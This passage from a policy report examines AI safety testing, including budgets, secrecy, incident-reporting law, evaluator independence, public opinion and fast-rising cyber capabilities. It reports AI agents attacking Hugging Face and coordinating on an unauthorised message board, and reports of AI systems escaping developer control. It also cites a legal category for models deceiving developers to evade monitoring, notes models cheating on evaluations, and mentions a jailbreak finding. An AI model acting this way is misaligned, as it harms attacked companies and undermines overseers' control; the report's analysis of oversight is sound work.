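These reasons do not justify keeping every result secret. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. The centre could likewise wait for a repair, then name the model, the kind of test, the result and the developer's response, but leave out instructions for an attack. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Republican U.S. Senator Ted Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports help outside researchers and warn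 American businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak finding and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a 3 August 2026 letter from five Democratic senators. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether the shutdown had prevented serious harm or interrupted customers' work over a minor flaw. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before the order, but that its findings had little influence on the decision.

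### Closer to the president

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre reports informally to the White House. This is worse for accountability than a formal reporting line. If a report disappears after a phone call from a White House official, Congress may not know whether to question that official or the Commerce Department, which is legally responsible for the centre.

Some critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but the halt shows that officials outside the centre can decide whether the public sees the results.

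Supporters hope that the centre's closeness to the president will bring it more money, but Congress had not approved an increase by early December. That closeness has already made the centre less independent.

On 4 October, Trump announced another body above the centre, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

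The other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. In the announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump told the Force to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. These aims will conflict if a test suggests that an American company should delay a model. The officials could settle such a conflict by reporting to the president, but the public could hold them accountable only if he released the report with their evidence and reasons.

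### What Congress and the FTC can find out

Members of both parties asked questions about AI testing that summer. The five Democratic senators asked what standards officials use to restrict a model, which agency decides, and whether outside experts can take part. They requested a reply within 30 days. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why publication had been halted. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had also sent the Treasury secretary questions about how the government tracks models that companies have not released (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

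The letters put the issues on record, but in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research and that the White House had not responded to the news agency's specific questions about CAISSI. An administration can ignore a letter from a member of the minority party with little consequence, but a committee majority can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or provide documents. Democrats will gain that power in both chambers on 3 January.

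Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Later that month, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

The FTC can force companies to produce documents and take them to court for deceiving customers. It normally keeps the evidence confidential while it investigates, so the public may learn little for months even if the inquiry is going well. Ferguson chairs the FTC and also sits on a body that is supposed to keep American AI ahead, which could raise doubts about the outcome of its investigation.

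### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Laws can require all developers to do what some already do voluntarily. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of experts advising the state's governor, recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. It did not endorse any particular bill. Three months later California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Several companies already had such frameworks, but before SB 53 they could drop a promise without breaking the law.

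SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list four kinds of incident that count:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
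- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable under this definition, even though hundreds of agents attacked a real company. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Only the fourth category might apply. The agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, but lawyers could argue over whether that was deception and whether it made a catastrophe more likely.

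New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition. It covers more incidents than an earlier version, which would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The Act generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois is due to require independent audits from 2028, which goes further than requiring companies to report on themselves.

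A company can report only what it notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. AI also has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which other dangerous industries study to find hazards before anyone is hurt.

California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes. The bad publicity from a court case would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

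The European Union has stronger powers. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from them, test their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers will affect safety budgets only if the Commission has enough skilled staff to use them and companies expect it to do so.

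### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 has no comparable penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), but a court cannot enforce a moral obligation.

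The companies have since agreed to some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December they are to create an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will check that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

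Outsiders will be able to see whether each company names an auditor on time, but they will find it much harder to judge the audit unless the company publishes what the auditor examined, what the auditor found and what the company withheld. A company could meet every deadline even if its auditor only reads its policies and never tests a model.

The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company tells customers that it follows the accord but secretly does not, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive, and investors who relied on it might sue. A company can reduce that risk by promising very little. The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company can leave without penalty, and is most likely to do so when compliance would delay an important product.

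Competition gives developers their own reason to want rules that apply to everyone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and said its September pause had hurt its competitive position. It proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it usually falls as models become more capable. It might help decide when a model needs stricter checks, but it does not measure whether the safeguards work.

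### Who can dismiss an independent evaluator

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators are fully independent only if they can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and keep working over time.

One paper examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there was no record that Kenya had run any of the models. Among the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, money and model access behind it were at most partly independent. UK AISI has public money and computing, but it too depends on developers for model access.

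Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further than occasional outside testing. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a developer. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators could watch models during training, when several of the year's incidents happened, instead of waiting for a nearly finished product. They could also ask engineers about a strange result the same day.

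Working closely with a developer can make evaluators less willing to criticise it. They may become friends with the people they check, or hope to work there later. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from publishing. The developer can also limit their access or end the arrangement, as it can with any outside evaluator it invites.

Payment creates a similar problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded by limiting the other work that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, making those companies' independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and creating a public body to inspect audit firms. AI evaluators have no equivalent inspector, and the accord does not require independent directors to hire the auditor.

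Developers could use contracts to make their evaluators more independent. They could pay several years' fees in advance into a fund they do not control, and let an independent board committee choose the evaluator. The contract could let the developer remove dangerous technical details from a report, but not its conclusions. It could allow the developer to dismiss the evaluator only for serious misconduct, and require the reason to be made public. Evaluators would also need legal protection, since researchers who probe a model without its developer's approval risk losing access or being sued.

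The United States has a stronger arrangement for nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry, and normally moves each inspector to another site within seven years. The inspectors see the plant every day, but its managers cannot dismiss them or withhold their pay. Anthropic and OpenAI could adopt the rotation and the fees on their own, but only a law could stop them from dismissing the evaluators.

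## How public opinion, staff and lobbying affect programmes

Politicians depend on voters, and AI developers depend on customers, investors and staff. If these groups would object, a government is less likely to let a testing budget lapse, and a developer is less likely to dismiss a critical evaluator. Since 2023, people in all these groups have pushed for more AI safety work or for less, but they have changed leaders' statements more often than their funding decisions.

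### How pressure reaches a decision

Voters affect a testing budget very indirectly. A member of Congress who thinks AI could lose them votes has to propose an amendment, persuade the Appropriations Committee to accept it, and find the money within a fixed total. Press coverage can speed this up by forcing a minister to answer for an incident the same week. Lobbyists skip most of these steps because they know which paragraph of a bill sets the budget and who is writing it.

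Customers can reduce a company's revenue and investors can reduce its share price, though investors may well prefer speed to safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI and that a record third of US wealth depended on shares. Anyone whose pension holds AI-related shares might lose money if developers slowed down.

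Staff have more leverage than most customers because few people can do frontier research. They can refuse a project or leave, and recruits can turn down a job offer. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive, and he was back within days. The directors who had removed him had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, so staff power doesn't always help those who want more caution.

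Pressure from employees also limited what Google built. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that rule in February 2025, less than seven years later.

### What the polls show

Most people in Britain and the United States say they want AI safety rules, and did so before the incidents of 2026. Gallup asked Americans about the choice between safety and speed in spring 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports a poll by the AP-NORC research centre, covered similar questions in autumn 2026. The British evidence is older and includes a survey by two research bodies,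 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI.

| Poll | People asked | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 3,513 UK adults, late 2024 | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Should the law make developers prove systems safe before release? | 87% yes |
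| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or cut rules to go faster? | 80% keep, 9% cut |
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Make developers meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

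The difference between 80% and 86% may come from the wording. Even if it is real, it is small given that AI agents attacked outside companies between the two polls. Public support was already very high in 2025, when Britain planned a flat budget for its institute, so the level of support cannot explain why ministers found more money a year later.

Answers also depend on the choices people get. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI. According to Elbalad News, 30% of Americans wanted developers to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* had likewise found Americans keener to slow AI than to stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. But Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing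 too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that slightly fewer than half of the people in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China "extremely" or "very" important. Quinnipiac's figure is probably higher because it includes people who answered "somewhat important".

### Support, priority and cost

People can support a policy without letting it decide their vote. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reported that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to back a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails for AI. The poll question covered that issue in isolation, while real candidates differ on dozens. Suppose 75% of voters prefer the stricter candidate, but only one in 100 of those would change their vote over it. The issue would then move 0.75% of the vote. If 3% of all voters would switch over fuel prices, that issue would move four times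 as many votes.

The economy, healthcare and the Iran war, not AI, were the leading issues for voters in the 2026 midterm elections, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). A voter who cared most about AI would have had trouble choosing a party, because 23% of Labow's respondents trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. In Britain, immigration, the economy and the health service led Ipsos's monthly survey of public concerns for much of 2025.

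People who fear AI may not fear the dangers that a testing institute studies. Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults about their fears in April 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that corrupt officials ranked first, AI harming politics third (51.9% were afraid or very afraid) and AI harming the economy seventh. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but about as many wanted it to protect workers. A government could therefore respond to public worry about AI by paying for job training instead of safety testing.

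Opposition to AI is strongest where people can see its effects. WSHU reported that 55% of Republicans, about 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats would oppose an AI data centre in their own community. Blocking one may slightly slow the growth of computing power, but it does not fund safety research.

None of the questions above involved paying for anything. Few voters would object to the direct cost, since the American centre's $10 million comes to about four cents per adult and UK AISI's £60 million to about £1.10. Slower development could hurt them much more by lowering share prices or delaying medical uses, and most people in the AP-NORC poll also rated economic growth as highly important. People who chose "even if it slows down AI development" accept delay in principle, but their answer doesn't show how much growth they would give up.

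### The letter from 1,100 employees

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They argued that such research could soon move too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

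On the first day, 1,134 AI insiders signed a request to Washington for a way to slow AI, according to The Next Web (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

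The companies themselves took different positions:

- OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development. Altman told reporters that it had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios.
- Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for such tools.
- Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.
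- Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Many people could sign the letter because it asked for little. As thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted the government to prepare ways of slowing down, but did not say it was time to use them. They disagreed about the rest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

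The signatories did not ask their employers for more compute for safety teams, a delay to any model or anything else, nor did they request a larger budget for government testers. Executives could sign the letter and continue developing the next model. Since OpenAI also helped with the wording, the letter looks more like an industry lobbying a government with its employees' help than a staff revolt.

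An earlier staff letter had far fewer signatures and more specific demands. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. A few weeks earlier, Vox had revealed that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' shares if they refused to sign such an agreement. OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the report and released former employees from them. This is one of the clearest cases of staff and journalists changing a developer's rules. The change mattered because former employees are among the few outsiders who know what happens inside the company.

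The 2026 letter could still be useful. Schulman said it helped to create common knowledge, meaning that people share a view and know that others share it. An OpenAI manager who wants to propose a joint limit can now point to senior people at Anthropic, Google and Meta who signed the same text. Staff at Google and OpenAI had used this reasoning earlier in a letter about military AI. They thought officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, but a public list of names makes this harder to do.

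### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a little-known 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported this the next day. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He suggested that rival laboratories might need to agree on a pace, or the industry might need to ban some advances temporarily. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our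 lives*.

In November the Associated Press wrote that after an Anthropic engineer resigned, Trump "made a series of policy changes". It named his new Super Intelligence Force as one result of that period. The AP gave only the order of events, though a reader could easily conclude that the resignation caused the changes.

At first, within about a week of the resignation, Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. But the voluntary accord with technology companies came three weeks after the resignation, and the Force almost a week after that. Coxon's warning could have had an effect in that time, but so could several other causes.

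The same Associated Press article gives one of them, saying that Trump asked companies to police themselves after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Those reports had begun in July. The midterm elections were also approaching, and in late September 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. He would have had reasons to act even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

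The new policies also have little in common with what Coxon wanted. He called for developers to slow down, whereas Trump told the Force to keep America ahead. The testing centre's budget remained $10 million. This is only weak evidence against a link between the resignation and the policies, because politicians often answer public alarm with whatever is easiest for them. The resignation probably increased the pressure to announce something, but there is no public evidence that it determined what Trump announced. Dated drafts from the White House would help settle this, particularly if they showed that officials had started work on the accord before 8 September.

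Coxon may have had more influence on the companies. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators four days after the resignation. But Amodei had signed the July letter, so he already believed that the industry needed a way to slow down. The resignation might have brought his announcement forward by a few weeks.

Some supporters of faster AI development called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the largest companies. Coxon said in an interview that he had decided alone and then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. Nonprofit researchers spread his statements quickly, and some of their funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Their help may explain why his warning reached more people than earlier ones had, but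 it has no bearing on whether he was right.

Joe Benton's quieter departure from Anthropic may have done more for a safety programme than Coxon's. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, the independent evaluator that examined the Hugging Face attack. METR gained a safety researcher who knows how a frontier developer works. Coxon had worked on making models more capable, so his departure took nobody from Anthropic's safety team.

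### Campaigns and scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI dangers, has asked for much more than the July signatories did. In March 2023 it published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major developer paused. Its 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Few signatories of either could penalise a company for ignoring them.

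The institute also grades developers. Its AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D. Grades are easy for journalists to report and for job applicants to compare, and an executive may dislike scoring below a rival. But, as with the scores for the White House commitments, a company can often improve its grade by writing a policy. A scorecard would better support safety budgets if it gave most of its marks for things that cost money, such as the share of compute that safety teams receive, and withheld those marks from companies that refuse to disclose the figures.

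### Political spending and requests for public money

The AI industry has more money for politics than governments spend on some testing bodies. In the table below, a super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a candidate.

| Spender | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, a super PAC | $125 million raised in 2025 | Supports candidates who want one national set of AI rules, and opposes some who back stricter state laws |
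| Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | Supports candidates in state elections who are friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | $20 million, February 2026 | A donation to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards |
| Meta | About $26 million in 2025 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | About $3 million each in 2025 | Federal lobbying |

Leading the Future raised more than 12 times the American testing centre's annual budget in its first few months. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress, as the first candidate to oppose. Such a campaign can influence policy whoever wins, because other legislators see that sponsoring a safety bill may bring them well-funded opposition.

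Developers have also asked governments to spend more on testing. In 2023 Anthropic urged Congress to give NIST another $15 million for its work on AI. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press. These requests cost the companies nothing, and a stronger centre would give them free expertise and assessments that customers might trust more than the companies' own.

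A developer can want both a stronger federal testing centre and weaker state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with a federal testing centre and receive relief from state AI laws in return. The centre might do better research as a result, but the companies would escape rules that courts can enforce. When a company asks for more testing money, legislators should therefore ask what else it wants in the same bill.

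Industry pressure has had mixed results. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of the state's present law, in September 2024 after OpenAI and Meta opposed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that large technology companies had lobbied for. Five months later Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave opponents of those laws some of what they had failed to get from Congress.

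Pressure for more testing money has achieved less in Washington. In April 2026, twenty-six organisations asked for an increase, and OpenAI agreed with them. No powerful group campaigned openly against the increase, but Congress had not raised the $10 million by early December. The lack of opposition didn't help much because nobody in the budget negotiations stood to lose anything by leaving the sum unchanged.

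### Gestures, fading attention and useful support

The protests against Project Maven and OpenAI's exit agreements succeeded for similar reasons. In each case, people asked one company for one change that it could make alone and outsiders could check. The Senate vote was also a single yes-or-no decision. Polls and broad letters, which lack such a specific request, have mostly led to statements.

Critics of public pressure argue that it rewards symbolic gestures. A president can get news coverage by signing an accord or appointing a task force in a day, whereas a government that hires 30 good testers has no results to show for a year. Companies are also tempted by gestures, since a new safety page impresses more people than an extra month of testing. The criticism is largely right about general demands for action, but it applies less to campaigns that demand a specific amount of funding by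 a specific date.

Public attention also fades, as Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem. In August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026).

The strongest argument that public pressure matters is that it helps people who already want to act. An official who asks the Treasury for more testers can cite a poll, and a safety researcher who wants to delay a release can point out that the chief scientist signed a letter about the danger of going too fast. Neither would persuade a determined opponent, but either might persuade undecided managers. Outsiders rarely see these conversations, so they can't tell how often this happens. Hubinger's reply to Coxon is a small example of a senior employee publicly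 agreeing with a critic of his own company.

A programme can also outlast the fear that created it. Congress set up the Transportation Security Administration two months after the 2001 attacks, and its officers still screen passengers at American airports. Its survival does not prove that the screening works. In 2015 news organisations reported that undercover government testers had carried banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers could not have known how often the screening failed, even after watching it for more than 13 years.

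## How fast-growing capabilities change the case

Airport screeners were looking for much the same weapons in 2015 as in 2002, but AI testers have to keep up with models that can change greatly within a single budget period. The usual measure of that change is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

### Four years of funding and ten doublings

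UK AISI tracks the time horizon for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at 4.7 months, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/*d*) in *n* months. Over the 48 months of the British settlement, a doubling time of 8 months gives six doublings, or 64-fold growth. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 10.2 doublings, or nearly 1,200-fold growth.

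| Period | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year (an American appropriation) | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Four years (the British settlement) | 64-fold | About 1,200-fold |
| Six years (the life of the centre's section in the American Leadership in AI Act) | 512-fold | About 41,000-fold |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 64-fold increase would raise that to about 17 hours, or two working days, and a 1,200-fold increase would raise it to about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. The same £60 million a year would have to cover either case. UK AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time by almost half before the four-year period began in April 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both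 trends.

Neither estimate is a forecast. The institute fitted its curve to a small number of models and calls it "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Growth could slow if developers run short of chips, data or money.

Risk also does not rise in proportion to task length, so a 1,200-fold increase in task length does not justify a safety budget 1,200 times as large. If an expert needs two days to steal a hospital's records, a model that can complete eight-week tasks is hardly more dangerous to that hospital than one that can complete two-day tasks. But a small improvement could matter a great deal if it let a model complete the last step of an attack. The harm also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards work and how well the hospital defends itself.

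### How tests wear out

METR's time horizons for software tasks show why a test stops working. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to a model six times and fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon at 50% success, and *β* controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. If the model completes nearly everything, METR can't tell from the data where the success rate falls, and *h* could be almost any large number.

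METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models then had a horizon of around 110 minutes. On 8 May 2026 METR updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

METR released a new version in November, with tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

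UK AISI's cyber tasks have also become too easy to measure the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though the institute limited it to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. The limit lets the institute compare old and new models, but the results understate what the new ones can do.

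The institute then built harder tests, including Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took control of the network in every completed run. The test took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute had expected the test to last until the following year (Metro Libre, *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*).

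Zero Energy can no longer measure how much the best models improve. The institute could still use it to find out when cheaper or freely available models catch up with Astra, since an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

The result also warrants some caution because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a fault in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

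### What new tests cost

Running a test can be cheap. According to Help Net Security, the median run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Most of the expense is staff time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because its staff have to repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated.

Building a test costs far more than running it. If ten specialists, each costing £150,000 a year, had spent five months on Zero Energy, their work would have cost the institute £625,000. Suppose the institute needs eight such tests at any time to cover different dangers. If each stays useful for six months, it has to build 16 a year for £10 million, a sixth of its planned budget. It would need only four a year, for £2.5 million, if each stayed useful for two years.

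Measuring human performance also costs more when tasks are longer. At $150 an hour, timing three experts on a one-hour task costs $450, while timing them on a 40-hour task costs $18,000. A set of 50 such tasks would cost $900,000. Testers can save money by asking experts to guess how long a task would take, as UK AISI does for more than half of its cyber tasks, but this makes the results less reliable.

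A programme that stopped funding new tests could go on publishing results for years, but the testers would already know that every new model would pass the old tests.

AI cannot yet take over this work. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### Higher stakes and less time

Under the expected-loss rule, a safeguard becomes more valuable as the danger grows, provided it remains as effective. Suppose a safeguard costs £5 million a year and halves a 2% annual chance of an attack that would cause £400 million in losses. It prevents £4 million of expected loss a year, so it is not worth buying. If better models raise the chance of an attack to 4%, the same safeguard prevents £8 million and is worth buying. But better models may also get past the safeguard more often. If it now stops only a fifth of attacks,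 it prevents £3.2 million and is again not worth buying.

Faster progress also leaves less time to learn. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can later withdraw. The AI Security Institute found that these models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The current gap is roughly how long governments have to prepare after they first see a dangerous skill in a closed model, and building Zero Energy took five months.

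The interval between closed models may also be getting shorter. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. At that pace, a danger that officials expected in two years would arrive in one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research.

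Findings also lose their value sooner. A minister who knew only that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on Zero Energy would badly underestimate GPT-6 Astra. If a finding loses half its remaining usefulness every six months instead of every twelve, it is worth half as much over its lifetime. This weakens the case for paying for any single test result and strengthens it for things that remain useful with the next model, such as testing software, secure computers and experienced staff.

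### Automated alignment research

AI might also make safety research cheaper. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study partly from Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.8 as a team of automated researchers to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models.

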